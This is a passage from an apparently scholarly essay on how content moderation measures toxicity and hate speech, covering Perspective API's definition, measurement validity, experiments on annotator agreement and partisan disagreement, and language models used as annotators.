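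Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone ...". The definition reflects a view about what conversation is for. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace it to a meeting between the developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves, and they presented moderation as a way to keep people talking, which is a reasonable value but excludes others.

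A service that cared mainly about what speech does to vulnerable groups might define its measure by the target of a comment instead of its tone. It would then catch a polite post claiming that pilgrims do not grieve for their children as others do. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses this kind of implicit hate speech. A service that cared about the quality of debate would choose another measure. Jigsaw built a separate set of models from 16 million comments that moderators at *The New York Times* had reviewed, and the newspaper's labels included "incoherent" and "unsubstantial". An editor might reject a polite comment for lacking substance even though it is not toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

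The annotators who labeled Perspective's training data used a slightly different definition of toxicity from the public one. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten paid online workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their views. Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough for the annotators, although the public definition requires both.

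| Comment | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | Likely to make someone leave | Public definition | Annotators' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tells a newcomer to shut up | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |
| Someone swears in a thread where everyone swears | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Someone politely posts forty paragraphs on bus timetables | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |

Changing "and" to "or" matters even if prejudice did not affect any label, because it changes what the service measures. A publisher who read only the public definition would not have known about the change. This is an example of what Alexandrova calls inattention.

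Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind the service, describes the score as reflecting a comment's similarity to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave. Rieder and Skop note that it does not indicate severity. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. They also note that the scores don't correspond to the level of agreement among annotators. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that seven in ten readers would object.

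### Whether the score captures the concept

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a thing a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers an operationalization. Their examples include software that American hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as high need. But Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so less money had been spent on them. In one system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Cost was a poor measure of need, however accurately the software predicted it.

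Jacobs and Wallach describe several tests for mismatches like this. The table applies four of them to Perspective, using evidence that Hartmann and colleagues collected.

| Test | What it asks | Evidence about Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the same input get a similar result later? | After retraining, 49 percent fewer prompts in one widely used collection counted as toxic |
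| Content validity | Does the measure use everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | It ignores who is speaking, to whom, and in what conversation |
| Discriminant validity | Does the measure pick up something other than the construct? | An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic |
| Predictive validity | Does the measure predict related things that were not used to build it? | People spent less time on social media feeds after researchers removed toxic posts |

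Several of these failures have little to do with anyone's values. New slurs are a good reason to retrain a model, but they hardly explain why about half of the old prompts were no longer rated toxic. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. People who disagree about how much rudeness to tolerate can agree that this is a mistake. A defender of the separation claim can fairly say that once the definition is settled, much of the argument about a measure is factual.

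The result about feeds is harder to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues take it as evidence against the assumption that toxic comments make people leave, and argue that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others. But Jigsaw's definition requires only that "someone" is likely to leave, so an insult likely to drive one person away can meet it even if it keeps ten others reading. The result is stronger evidence against using the score to predict how a whole audience will behave.

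Applying the word "someone" also requires a value judgment. "I am a gay man" is not rude, but models rated sentences like it as toxic because, Rieder and Skop explain, words for identities appeared unusually often in the toxic training comments. The developers reduced the problem by adding Wikipedia articles that used the words innocently. But suppose a prejudiced reader would leave a discussion because a gay man had joined it. A model that perfectly predicted who would leave would then rate the sentence as toxic under the annotators' instructions. To exclude the sentence, the developers have to decide whose departure matters.

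Readers' reactions vary widely. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. A developer can average these reactions, but doing so is also a decision about whose reactions count.

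Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should have such disputes openly. Two groups that agree on what a construct means but not on how to measure it are arguing about the assumptions behind the measurement. If they disagree about what the construct means, they are arguing about values, and putting that argument in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

Policy-steerable models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma make it easier to follow this advice, because a service can replace "someone" with "a member of the group under discussion" by editing the prompt. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track changes to prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models.

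### Two causes, one video

To show that values distort answers, an experiment has to keep the evidence and the question the same while changing something that shouldn't matter. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) did this in *'They Saw a Protest'* with a video of a political demonstration. They told half the participants that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that the demonstrators were outside a campus recruitment office protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the American military's policy on gay service members.

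In the study described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, participants played jurors in a lawsuit. The imaginary protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration, and the police replied that the protesters had been threatening onlookers and blocking the way into a building. American law protects speech but not conduct of that sort, so the jurors were supposed to decide what had happened, not whether they agreed with the protest.

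The jurors' values affected what they said had happened. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, people with opposing cultural outlooks who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. People with the same outlook also disagreed sharply when they had heard different accounts of what the protest was about. Kahan and colleagues describe the influence as unconscious, so asking jurors to be honest would not remove it.

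One objection is that "threatened" is not a purely factual word, so the jurors may have seen the same events but drawn the line in different places. A juror who is strict about how close a protester may stand to a pedestrian would find more threats than a lenient one. That might explain why people with different outlooks disagreed about the same protest, but a juror with a fixed standard should apply it to both causes. A crowd outside a clinic may also be more frightening than the same crowd outside a recruitment office, but that alone would not explain why people who thought they were watching the same protest disagreed along cultural lines. The jurors' values apparently changed either what they saw or the standard they applied, and premise three rules out both unless the policy told them to change the standard.

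The jurors were not trained moderators, and a video of a crowd leaves more room for interpretation than most written posts. Still, services do have to judge such videos. Suppose a user posts film of the procession with the caption "Pilgrims block an ambulance", and the policy forbids false claims that members of a religion have endangered others. To decide whether the caption is false, reviewers first have to decide whether the people in the film blocked anything.

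The company could have one reviewer answer that question without seeing the caption or knowing who was marching. This would hide the marchers' cause, which is the information that divided the jurors. But the method would work poorly for many other rules, because a reviewer who can't see who is speaking, or why, can't tell an insult from a post that quotes the insult to condemn it.

Another approach is to ask reviewers narrower questions. Reviewers who disagree about whether the pilgrims obstructed the ambulance may agree that it stood still for forty seconds while people crossed in front of it. Someone must still decide whether forty seconds amounts to obstruction, but the rule-writers can do that before they know whose procession it is.

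## Experiments on labeling facts and labeling violations

Asking reviewers narrower questions, such as how long the ambulance stood still, can keep their values out of a verdict. This works only if people can set aside their own opinions when given a standard, and if they report the same facts whether or not a verdict depends on the answer. Experiments support the first assumption much better than the second.

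### Opinions and guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two reasons for collecting labels. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should encourage annotators to follow their own views. A company that wants a classifier to apply its policy should instead have all annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. Many existing datasets do neither. For example, one set of criteria for hate speech includes using a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves each annotator to decide which hashtags are problematic.

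To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people in Britain to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were hard to label; in an earlier project, three annotators had split two to one on each.

| Group | What annotators received | Agreement between pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
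| Short definition | A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | The same question, with full guidelines and a request for objective judgments | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition covered posts that are abusive and target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. People who had only that definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their opinions, and the posts that caused disagreement within each group did not differ systematically. Agreement rose only in the group with detailed guidelines, which settled more of the cases. The researchers also asked that group for objective judgments and told its members to disregard their feelings, so the guidelines may not account for the whole rise.

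### How 74 percent agreement becomes a kappa of 0.20

Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Twenty annotators make 190 pairs. If 14 of them call a post hateful and 6 do not, 91 pairs agree that it is hateful and 15 agree that it is not, so 106 of the 190 pairs agree, or 56 percent. Averaging this figure over all the posts gives the observed agreement, *A*. As with the models that judged responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, kappa then corrects for *C*, the agreement expected by chance:

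κ = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each gave one label to a random 80 percent of posts and the other label to the rest, they would still agree on about 68 percent of posts (0.8² + 0.2²).

The group that gave personal views came very close to this. With *A* = 0.739 and κ = 0.20, the formula gives *C* = (0.739 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.674, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The annotators therefore beat chance by 6.5 percentage points out of a possible 32.6, a ratio of 0.20. Chance agreement was 0.68 for the short definition and 0.71 for the detailed guidelines. Since it hardly changed, the jump to 0.78 reflects a real increase in agreement.

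Kappa does not show where the remaining disagreement lies. With the detailed guidelines, 6.3 percent of pairs still disagreed. That could come from a single dissenter on each of about 126 posts, which would look like scattered carelessness, or from an even split on each of 24 posts, which would suggest that the guidelines did not settle those posts at all. Röttger and colleagues expect any guidelines to have gaps, which they say annotators have to fill with their own judgment.

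### Agreement on a standard that somebody chose

The experiment is strong evidence that people can apply a standard that someone gives them. The groups differed only by chance and in their instructions, and other annotators had already disagreed about the posts. This supports the view that enforcement adds no value judgments to those of the rule-writers, because the detailed guidelines and the request for objective judgments evidently replaced much of what annotators would otherwise have contributed.

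Annotators can agree closely on how to apply a standard that is not neutral. Guidelines that counted every joke about dentists as hate speech might produce a kappa just as high. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen et al., 2022) lists choices that go into any definition of hate speech, including which groups it protects, whether insults to a dominant group count and whether it matters who is speaking. Belgian criminal law, for instance, protects groups defined by language, and Dutch law does not. Annotators in the two countries could each apply their own law with perfect consistency and still disagree about whether an insult to French speakers is hate speech.

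Agreement also does not show that annotators have read the standard correctly. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts under the policy of the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers worked separately and reached a kappa of 0.813, slightly higher than Röttger and colleagues' best group. But of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labeled, the team judged 16.3 percent safe. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers may have agreed on a reading the company would reject, or the company may have applied its own policy badly.

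Annotators can also agree because they misunderstand the task in the same way. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations in which 123 people had each rated whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely. If every rater had made this mistake, they would have agreed closely on the wrong labels.

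### A forbidden feature without a violation

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the other assumption, that people report the same facts when a verdict depends on them. They invented four codes, each forbidding three features. One group of participants answered yes or no about each feature without seeing the code, and the researchers recorded a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group read the code, decided whether an item broke it and then marked the features that justified the verdict. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labeled each item.

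In all four settings, people reported that a forbidden feature was present more often than they judged that the rule against it was broken, although logically the two methods should give the same result.

| Code | Forbidden features | Extra violations when people reported only features |
|---|---|---|
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 percentage points |
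| Dogs in apartments | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 percentage points |

Balagopalan and colleagues also give gaps that ignore direction, of about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. These are harder to interpret because, with only 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points on items that a fifth of people flag. The fact that the differences mostly ran in the same direction is better evidence.

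The gap was usually larger on contested items, defined as those with at least 20 percent disagreement about the features. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 37.8 percent of all the meals and for up to 63.3 percent of the contested ones. Comments did not fit this pattern. The labels differed significantly for only 3.5 percent of all comments and 4.9 percent of uncontested ones. A test with the usual 5 percent cut-off can flag that many items by chance, so these figures are almost no evidence about individual comments. The evidence for an effect on comments, the setting closest to content moderation, is mostly the small average difference.

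The researchers also chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. The average gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of posts, most of which contain nothing doubtful.

### Testing for context and wording

People who saw the pet code may have judged whether a dog was large for an apartment, while the others judged whether it was large for a dog. If so, the two groups were answering different factual questions. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what its answers were for. People labeling dogs, for example, learned that the researchers wanted to know which animals would suit small indoor spaces.

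The gap remained with the added context, which made no significant difference to what people reported about meals and dogs. For comments, the context raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4 to 10 percent. Labelers in that setting had learned the purpose was to find "respectful" comments, which may have made them stricter about rudeness, though the experiment did not test this.

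The wording of the verdict did not explain the gap either, since asking whether something complied with the code gave much the same results, on a sample of the items, as asking whether it violated the code. Having people give their verdict before or after considering the features also made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that people who reported features found more of them only because the questions drew attention to those features.

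### Harsher classifiers

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of label and scored them against people's verdicts. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on reports of features were less accurate and wrongly removed more content. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would from making 20 to 40 percent of the labels wrong at random, or from discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1 percent, while training the smaller one on verdicts improved it by 5.5 percent. But results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and for some models the difference was not significant on the stricter of two tests.

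Calling these removals wrong assumes that the verdicts are right. A landlord who meant to exclude every large dog could reply that the classifier followed the code and people were too lenient. The landlord would then use the reports of features as reference labels, and the classifier trained on verdicts would make more errors, because it would miss violations. Somebody has to decide which labels represent the rule before anyone can calculate an accuracy score.

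### Caution or purpose

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh a wrong accusation more heavily than a wrong description. Misjudging a dog's size is only a factual mistake, but wrongly finding a violation may hurt the dog's owner. People who think this way will want to be surer before they call a dog too large. In *Study*, an MIT News article, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the researchers "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

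Some of the results fit caution as an explanation. Caution should matter most when people are in doubt, and for meals the gap was much larger on contested items. It should also persist when the wording changes from "violates" to "complies", since the owner suffers the same harm either way. But if people were worried about harming others, one might expect the largest gaps when they judged what a person wore or wrote. Meals showed one of the largest gaps, even though judging a plate of fried food harms nobody's reputation. This is only weak evidence against caution, because the features of the meals may have been vaguer.

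People may instead have read each rule in light of its purpose. A bowl of grapes is high in sugar, but hardly anyone would think a school meal policy was meant to forbid it. The baker who was delighted that the pilgrims "came through like locusts" compared them to insects, but most readers would still let the post stay up. The feature is clearly present in both cases, so caution cannot explain the leniency.

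*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) indirectly supports this explanation. In the study, 115 people and 13 language models judged whether someone had broken rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. Their judgments depended on both the rule's text and its purpose. The added-context experiment does not rule out such an effect in Balagopalan and colleagues' results, because people who learned that school meals should be wholesome still had to say whether the sugar content was high, not whether the school should refuse the meal.

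One result seems to count against the purpose explanation. For 11 of the 12 features, people who gave verdicts also reported the feature itself less often, even though someone who allows the grapes could still report that they contain sugar. But these participants marked features as reasons for their verdict, so they may have left a feature unmarked because they didn't consider it a reason to refuse the meal, rather than because they thought it was absent.

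Part of the gap could also arise because people answering three questions have three chances to say yes by mistake, while people giving a single verdict may have only one. If the chance of a mistaken yes is 10 percent per question, the chance of at least one in three questions is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). This cannot be the whole explanation, because the individual features showed a gap too.

A better experiment would include items with a clear but harmless feature and items with a doubtful but harmful one. Labelers should be lenient mainly toward the doubtful items if they are being cautious, and mainly toward the harmless ones if they are considering the rule's purpose. Experimenters could also vary how long labelers have to answer. Nunes and colleagues report earlier evidence that people rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds than when they must wait fifteen.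 If purpose explains the gap, the gap should grow when labelers hurry, as paid moderators have to.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people are making unwritten exceptions for grapes and cheerful bakers, a policy team can identify those exceptions from their verdicts and write them into the rule. If people are demanding more certainty before they accuse anyone, the team has to decide how much certainty it wants. In both cases, people who give verdicts are adding something that isn't in the rule. The team can prevent this by asking people only to report features, but then the rule-writers have to accept every removal that the rule literally requires.

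Balagopalan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that judging violations "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". Their results show only that one simple decomposition, with three features and no exceptions, fails to match people's verdicts. A more complicated one may come much closer. Oesterling and colleagues described conversations about drugs and weapons using a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, meant to record what a text mentions without judging it. Simple rules that combined these concepts with "and" and "or" matched between 71 and 91 percent of the safety labels, depending on who or what had supplied the labels. This match suggests that much of a verdict can follow from facts and a rule. It doesn't suggest that rule-writers could have produced the rule beforehand, because a program worked out the rules from existing verdicts.

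### What Röttger's annotators were judging

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that Röttger's experiment does not bear on their finding because all its annotators were judging facts. They say that one group reported their own beliefs about what is hateful, the other reported whether a post met somebody else's criteria, and neither had to decide whether a post violated a content policy.

Röttger and colleagues asked annotators with the detailed guidelines whether a post met "the criteria for hate speech", not whether it was a violation. Nothing in the question suggested that anyone would remove the post. If people are more lenient when they think they are accusing someone, these annotators had little reason to be lenient. A company could therefore get very consistent labels from such guidelines and still train a classifier that removes more than its own reviewers would.

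Calling both kinds of judgment factual is much less convincing. An annotator who finds a post hateful is evaluating it, even though it is a fact about the annotator that they find it hateful. The short definition also contains the thick term "abusive", and people who had only that definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their opinions. The features in Balagopalan's own comment code, such as obscene language, raise some of the same problems. The researchers acknowledge that such features are subjective, but they classify a question by whether it asks for a verdict, not by whether its terms are evaluative, so an annotator can make a value judgment in answering what they call a factual question.

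The two experiments are compatible because kappa measures how closely the members of one group agree, while Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much the average answers of two groups differed. A group of twenty people who label features and a group of twenty who give verdicts could each reach a kappa of 0.78 even if one group found many more violations than the other.

Detailed guidelines might also narrow the gap. Balagopalan's codes used undefined phrases such as "large sized", so they resemble Röttger's short definition more than the full guidelines. If the gap comes from doubtful cases or missing exceptions, it should shrink under a code that defines "large" by weight and lists its exceptions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same detailed guidelines and telling only one group that answering yes will remove the post.

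### Language models as annotators

Companies increasingly use language models to produce labels, so it matters whether models show the same gap. The recent studies address closely related questions but don't repeat the comparison. Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy they gave to several models. When the models had only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and brought their labels closer to the annotators'.

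This resembles the human result, since a bare description of a feature led to more flagged violations than a fuller rule. But Majumdar and colleagues changed the rule and kept the question the same, while Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question and kept the rule the same. The detailed rules included exceptions, which may explain why the models flagged fewer violations.

Even with exceptions, the models still had to choose which part of the policy to apply. Gemma 4 often labeled a post rude when Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe. In those cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, so these citations may not show why the models chose their labels.

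An older study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested three models on 928 home security videos, and human annotators had identified a theft or break-in in 39 percent of them. Gemini 1.0 never answered yes when asked whether a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in about 45 percent of cases. This doesn't contradict the human experiment, because no rule linked the two questions. Someone can sensibly call the police about a stranger trying door handles without being sure that a crime is under way.

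*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares models' answers about what people should get with their predictions of what people will get. The instruction "You are the sole decision maker" kept the two sets of answers different even after the researchers deleted the word "should". If models that label posts respond similarly, a company could change its labels without changing the policy's wording, by telling the model that it is deciding a case rather than describing a post.

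More basically, it is also unclear whether models apply the written standard at all. Terms like "hate speech" appear often in training data, so if the policy's definition matches the usual meaning, a model can give the right labels without using the definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that ordinary performance scores cannot separate the effect of a definition from associations with the label's name when both lead to the same answers. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that when the reference labels are inconsistent, closer agreement with them may not mean better measurement.

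*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a way to test whether a model follows the definitions it is given or relies on what it already associates with the category names. Researchers swap the names but leave the definitions in place, so that the definition of a protest might appear under the name of some other event. A model that follows the definitions will use the swapped names. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) uses a less artificial test, replacing one definition of a concept such as hate speech with a competing one. Because rephrasing a definition can also change a model's labels, the paper compares the effect of switching definitions with the effect of rephrasing the same one.

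Majumdar and colleagues found a case where a written policy had too little influence. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, did much worse on random Bluesky posts than the general model Meta built it from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. A policy team could run a simple version of these tests to check whether its own classifier follows instructions. It could add a sentence to the policy allowing people to compare festival crowds to insects, then see whether the locust post stays up.

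## Why annotators and moderators disagree, and whose answer is used

Detailed guidelines help annotators agree much more, but they still disagree about some posts. Suppose three annotators label the locust post and only one thinks the policy allows it. A company that needs a single reference label will usually take the majority's answer and discard the other. Depending on why the third annotator disagreed, the company may be discarding a mistake or settling a dispute about what people are allowed to say.

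### Four reasons for a split vote

The third annotator may have made an error, such as clicking the wrong button. The text may be ambiguous, because a complaint about a swarm can express annoyance at crowds or contempt for pilgrims. Context may be missing, such as an earlier message that might show which the writer meant. Or all three annotators may understand the post the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

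Their values conflict only in the last case. A company can reduce errors by having annotators check their work, supply missing context by showing them the whole conversation, and add a clause on how to treat posts with two plausible readings. None of these steps will settle a disagreement about values.

Raw disagreement rates include disagreement from all four causes, and error alone can produce a lot of it. If three annotators with identical values choose between two labels, and each mislabels a random 10 percent of posts, they will disagree on 27 percent of posts (3 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each mislabels 20 percent, they will disagree on 48 percent.

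How often people agree also depends on which posts they are judging. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed closely when they labeled posts under Bluesky's policy. But when two of the researchers reviewed only the hard cases, on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had disagreed, and judged which model had made the better decision, their kappa was 0.27.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) tried to separate the causes of disagreement between annotators. Three annotators in each of six languages read Reddit comments with the surrounding conversation. When they thought a comment implied something toxic, they wrote down the implication and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether it was negative. The annotators then went back over their answers for 47 English comments that all three had agreed implied something toxic, to work out why those answers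 differed.

| Outcome for the comment as a whole | Meaning | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The annotators gave the same answers throughout | 2 |
| Error | The only differences were mistakes | 3 |
| Orthogonal | The answers differed but could all be correct | 15 |
| Subjective | The answers came from different, defensible readings | 17 |
| Disjunct | No other category could explain at least one difference | 10 |

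The researchers put differences that merely followed from an earlier answer in a "conditional" category and left them out of the counts. The table lists a comment with several kinds of difference under whichever of those categories is furthest down.

Annotators' answers can differ without conflicting. For a comment about a protest in Belgium, one annotator recorded that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters, and the others recorded only that the police had behaved badly. In a harder case, a commenter wanted to put Antifa and the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in one cell to "fight it out". The annotators could not agree on whether the commenter was wishing harm on the two groups or accusing them of bad behavior.

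For 20 of the 47 comments, the annotators agreed once they had corrected their mistakes. Even in the "subjective" cases, they mostly disagreed about what a comment meant. In one, they differed over whether a remark was aimed at the Republican Party, at Republicans or at far-right supporters of Donald Trump.

This is good evidence that apparent disagreement can have little to do with values, but it doesn't show how often that is true in moderation. The sample is small, and the annotators classified their own disagreements. The analysis also covered only comments they had already agreed were toxic, so it left out any conflict of values over whether a comment might be toxic. Their kappa on that question was only 0.35 across all the English comments.

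### When the author is unknown

Annotators can disagree about a post containing a reclaimed slur because they don't know who wrote it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities labeled 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, seeing only the text. They were asked whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, annotators were generally less willing to report a post when they imagined an author from the group. Two people with the same values could therefore give opposite labels because they assumed different authors.

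Adding context does not always reduce disagreement. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took posts about eight groups and had a language model invent a comment before and after each one. With the comments added, disagreement between members of the group discussed and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. A conversation can resolve one ambiguity and introduce another point of disagreement. Invented conversations may also be less informative than real ones.

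### Differences between groups

Careless errors should mostly cancel out when researchers compare large groups, so a consistent gap between groups is better evidence of differing values than a split among three people. Sap and colleagues found such gaps in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), an influential early paper based on two online studies with demographically and politically diverse participants. Conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so general strictness or leniency can't explain both results.

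*ModelCitizens* is a larger comparison, with 828 American annotators and 6,822 posts. The statements in the posts come from a collection of machine-generated text, and most posts also include an invented conversation. Three members of the group mentioned in each post and three outsiders rated its toxicity, and the two sides' labels differed for 27.5 percent of posts. Overall, outsiders labeled more posts toxic than group members did. Posts about Asian people were an exception, since outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

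Each side had only three people, so some of that 27.5 percent must be due to chance. If 30 percent of a population would call a post toxic, two randomly chosen groups of three from that population will reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. The consistent direction of the differences is more informative than their number.

Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators whether a post would be toxic *to the group it mentioned*, which requires outsiders to predict other people's reactions. An outsider who gets this wrong may lack knowledge rather than hold different values. In that case, the remedy would be to ask members of the group, as Suvarna and colleagues recommend.

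Asking the group works only if its members agree, and in Chance and colleagues' study they mostly did not. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement much like kappa, was at most 0.33 for every question about every slur. For whether to report a post, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25. Some of the disagreement may reflect the study's design, because the annotators had no training and knew nothing about who wrote the posts. Some of the lowest figures could also come from questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, which lowers alpha as it does kappa. The researchers recruited through organizations for people who work in AI, and they don't claim that their sample represents anyone else. Still, interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that their personal histories with the words contributed to the disagreement.

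*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), the largest of these studies, analyzed the judgments of 16,221 American crowd workers who were asked directly about removing comments, using 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It compared people who had rated the same comment and adjusted for age, education and politics. Women had a 33 percent probability of wanting a comment removed, against 30 percent for men. The probability was 39 percent for Asian respondents, 35 percent for Black respondents and 33 percent for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33 percent for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, against 31 percent for others.

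Women and Asian respondents did not rate the comments as more toxic than their counterparts did, but they wanted more of them removed. This looks more like a difference in values than in perception.

Hardly any of this evidence tests the separation claim directly, because the annotators were not applying a detailed policy. The claim allows people to have different opinions as long as they can set them aside when they apply a policy. The closest evidence comes from *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), in which annotators judged Arabic posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.366 when they gave their own opinions and 0.522 when they applied Facebook's Community Standards. The written standard raised agreement, but by much less than the detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested. A decisive experiment would give two groups with opposed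 opinions the same detailed guidelines and measure how much of the gap between them remained.

### Agreeing that a headline is false

People can also agree on the facts about a post and disagree on what to do with it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two headlines each, one favoring each party. They told all participants that fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false.

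| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some participants did not believe the fact-checkers and still rated a headline accurate, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who accepted that it was false. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The result was similar for eight headlines that both parties considered about equally inaccurate. People who accept a correction may differ from others in their party in ways the survey did not measure, but the gap is too large and too stable for beliefs about accuracy to explain most of it. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, an experiment with 2,564 respondents, also found partisan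 differences over removing misinformation about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change, even among respondents with accurate beliefs.

A defender of the separation claim can argue that this result fits the claim, because Appel and colleagues asked people what a company *should* do, which is a question for rule-writers. A Republican who dislikes removing false headlines could presumably still identify them for a company whose policy forbids them.

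In the same experiment, partisanship affected judgments of fact, which premise three rules out. Even after the researchers had told participants whether the headlines were accurate, Democrats rated 25 percent of pro-Democratic headlines as accurate but only 11 percent of pro-Republican ones. Republicans rated 32 percent of pro-Republican headlines as accurate and 21 percent of pro-Democratic ones. Democrats were also less willing to remove headlines that helped their own party (64 percent) than headlines that helped Republicans (75 percent), and beliefs about accuracy accounted for roughly three-fifths of that difference. Republicans were equally willing to remove both kinds.

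### The same order, a different cut-off

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict this picture of partisan conflict. In December 2023, the researchers asked 3,357 Americans what they would do with hate speech if they ran a social media platform, randomly varying which group the posts targeted, who had written them and how severe they were.

Members of both parties were more likely to remove posts targeting Black or Jewish people than those targeting white people. Both were more willing to remove posts with worse language, and neither was harsher on posts from the other party. The main exception was that only Democrats prioritized removing posts targeting Palestinians over those targeting white people. Participants did not realize how much the two parties agreed. Democrats, for example, overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts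 attacking white people and underestimated how often they would remove those attacking Black people.

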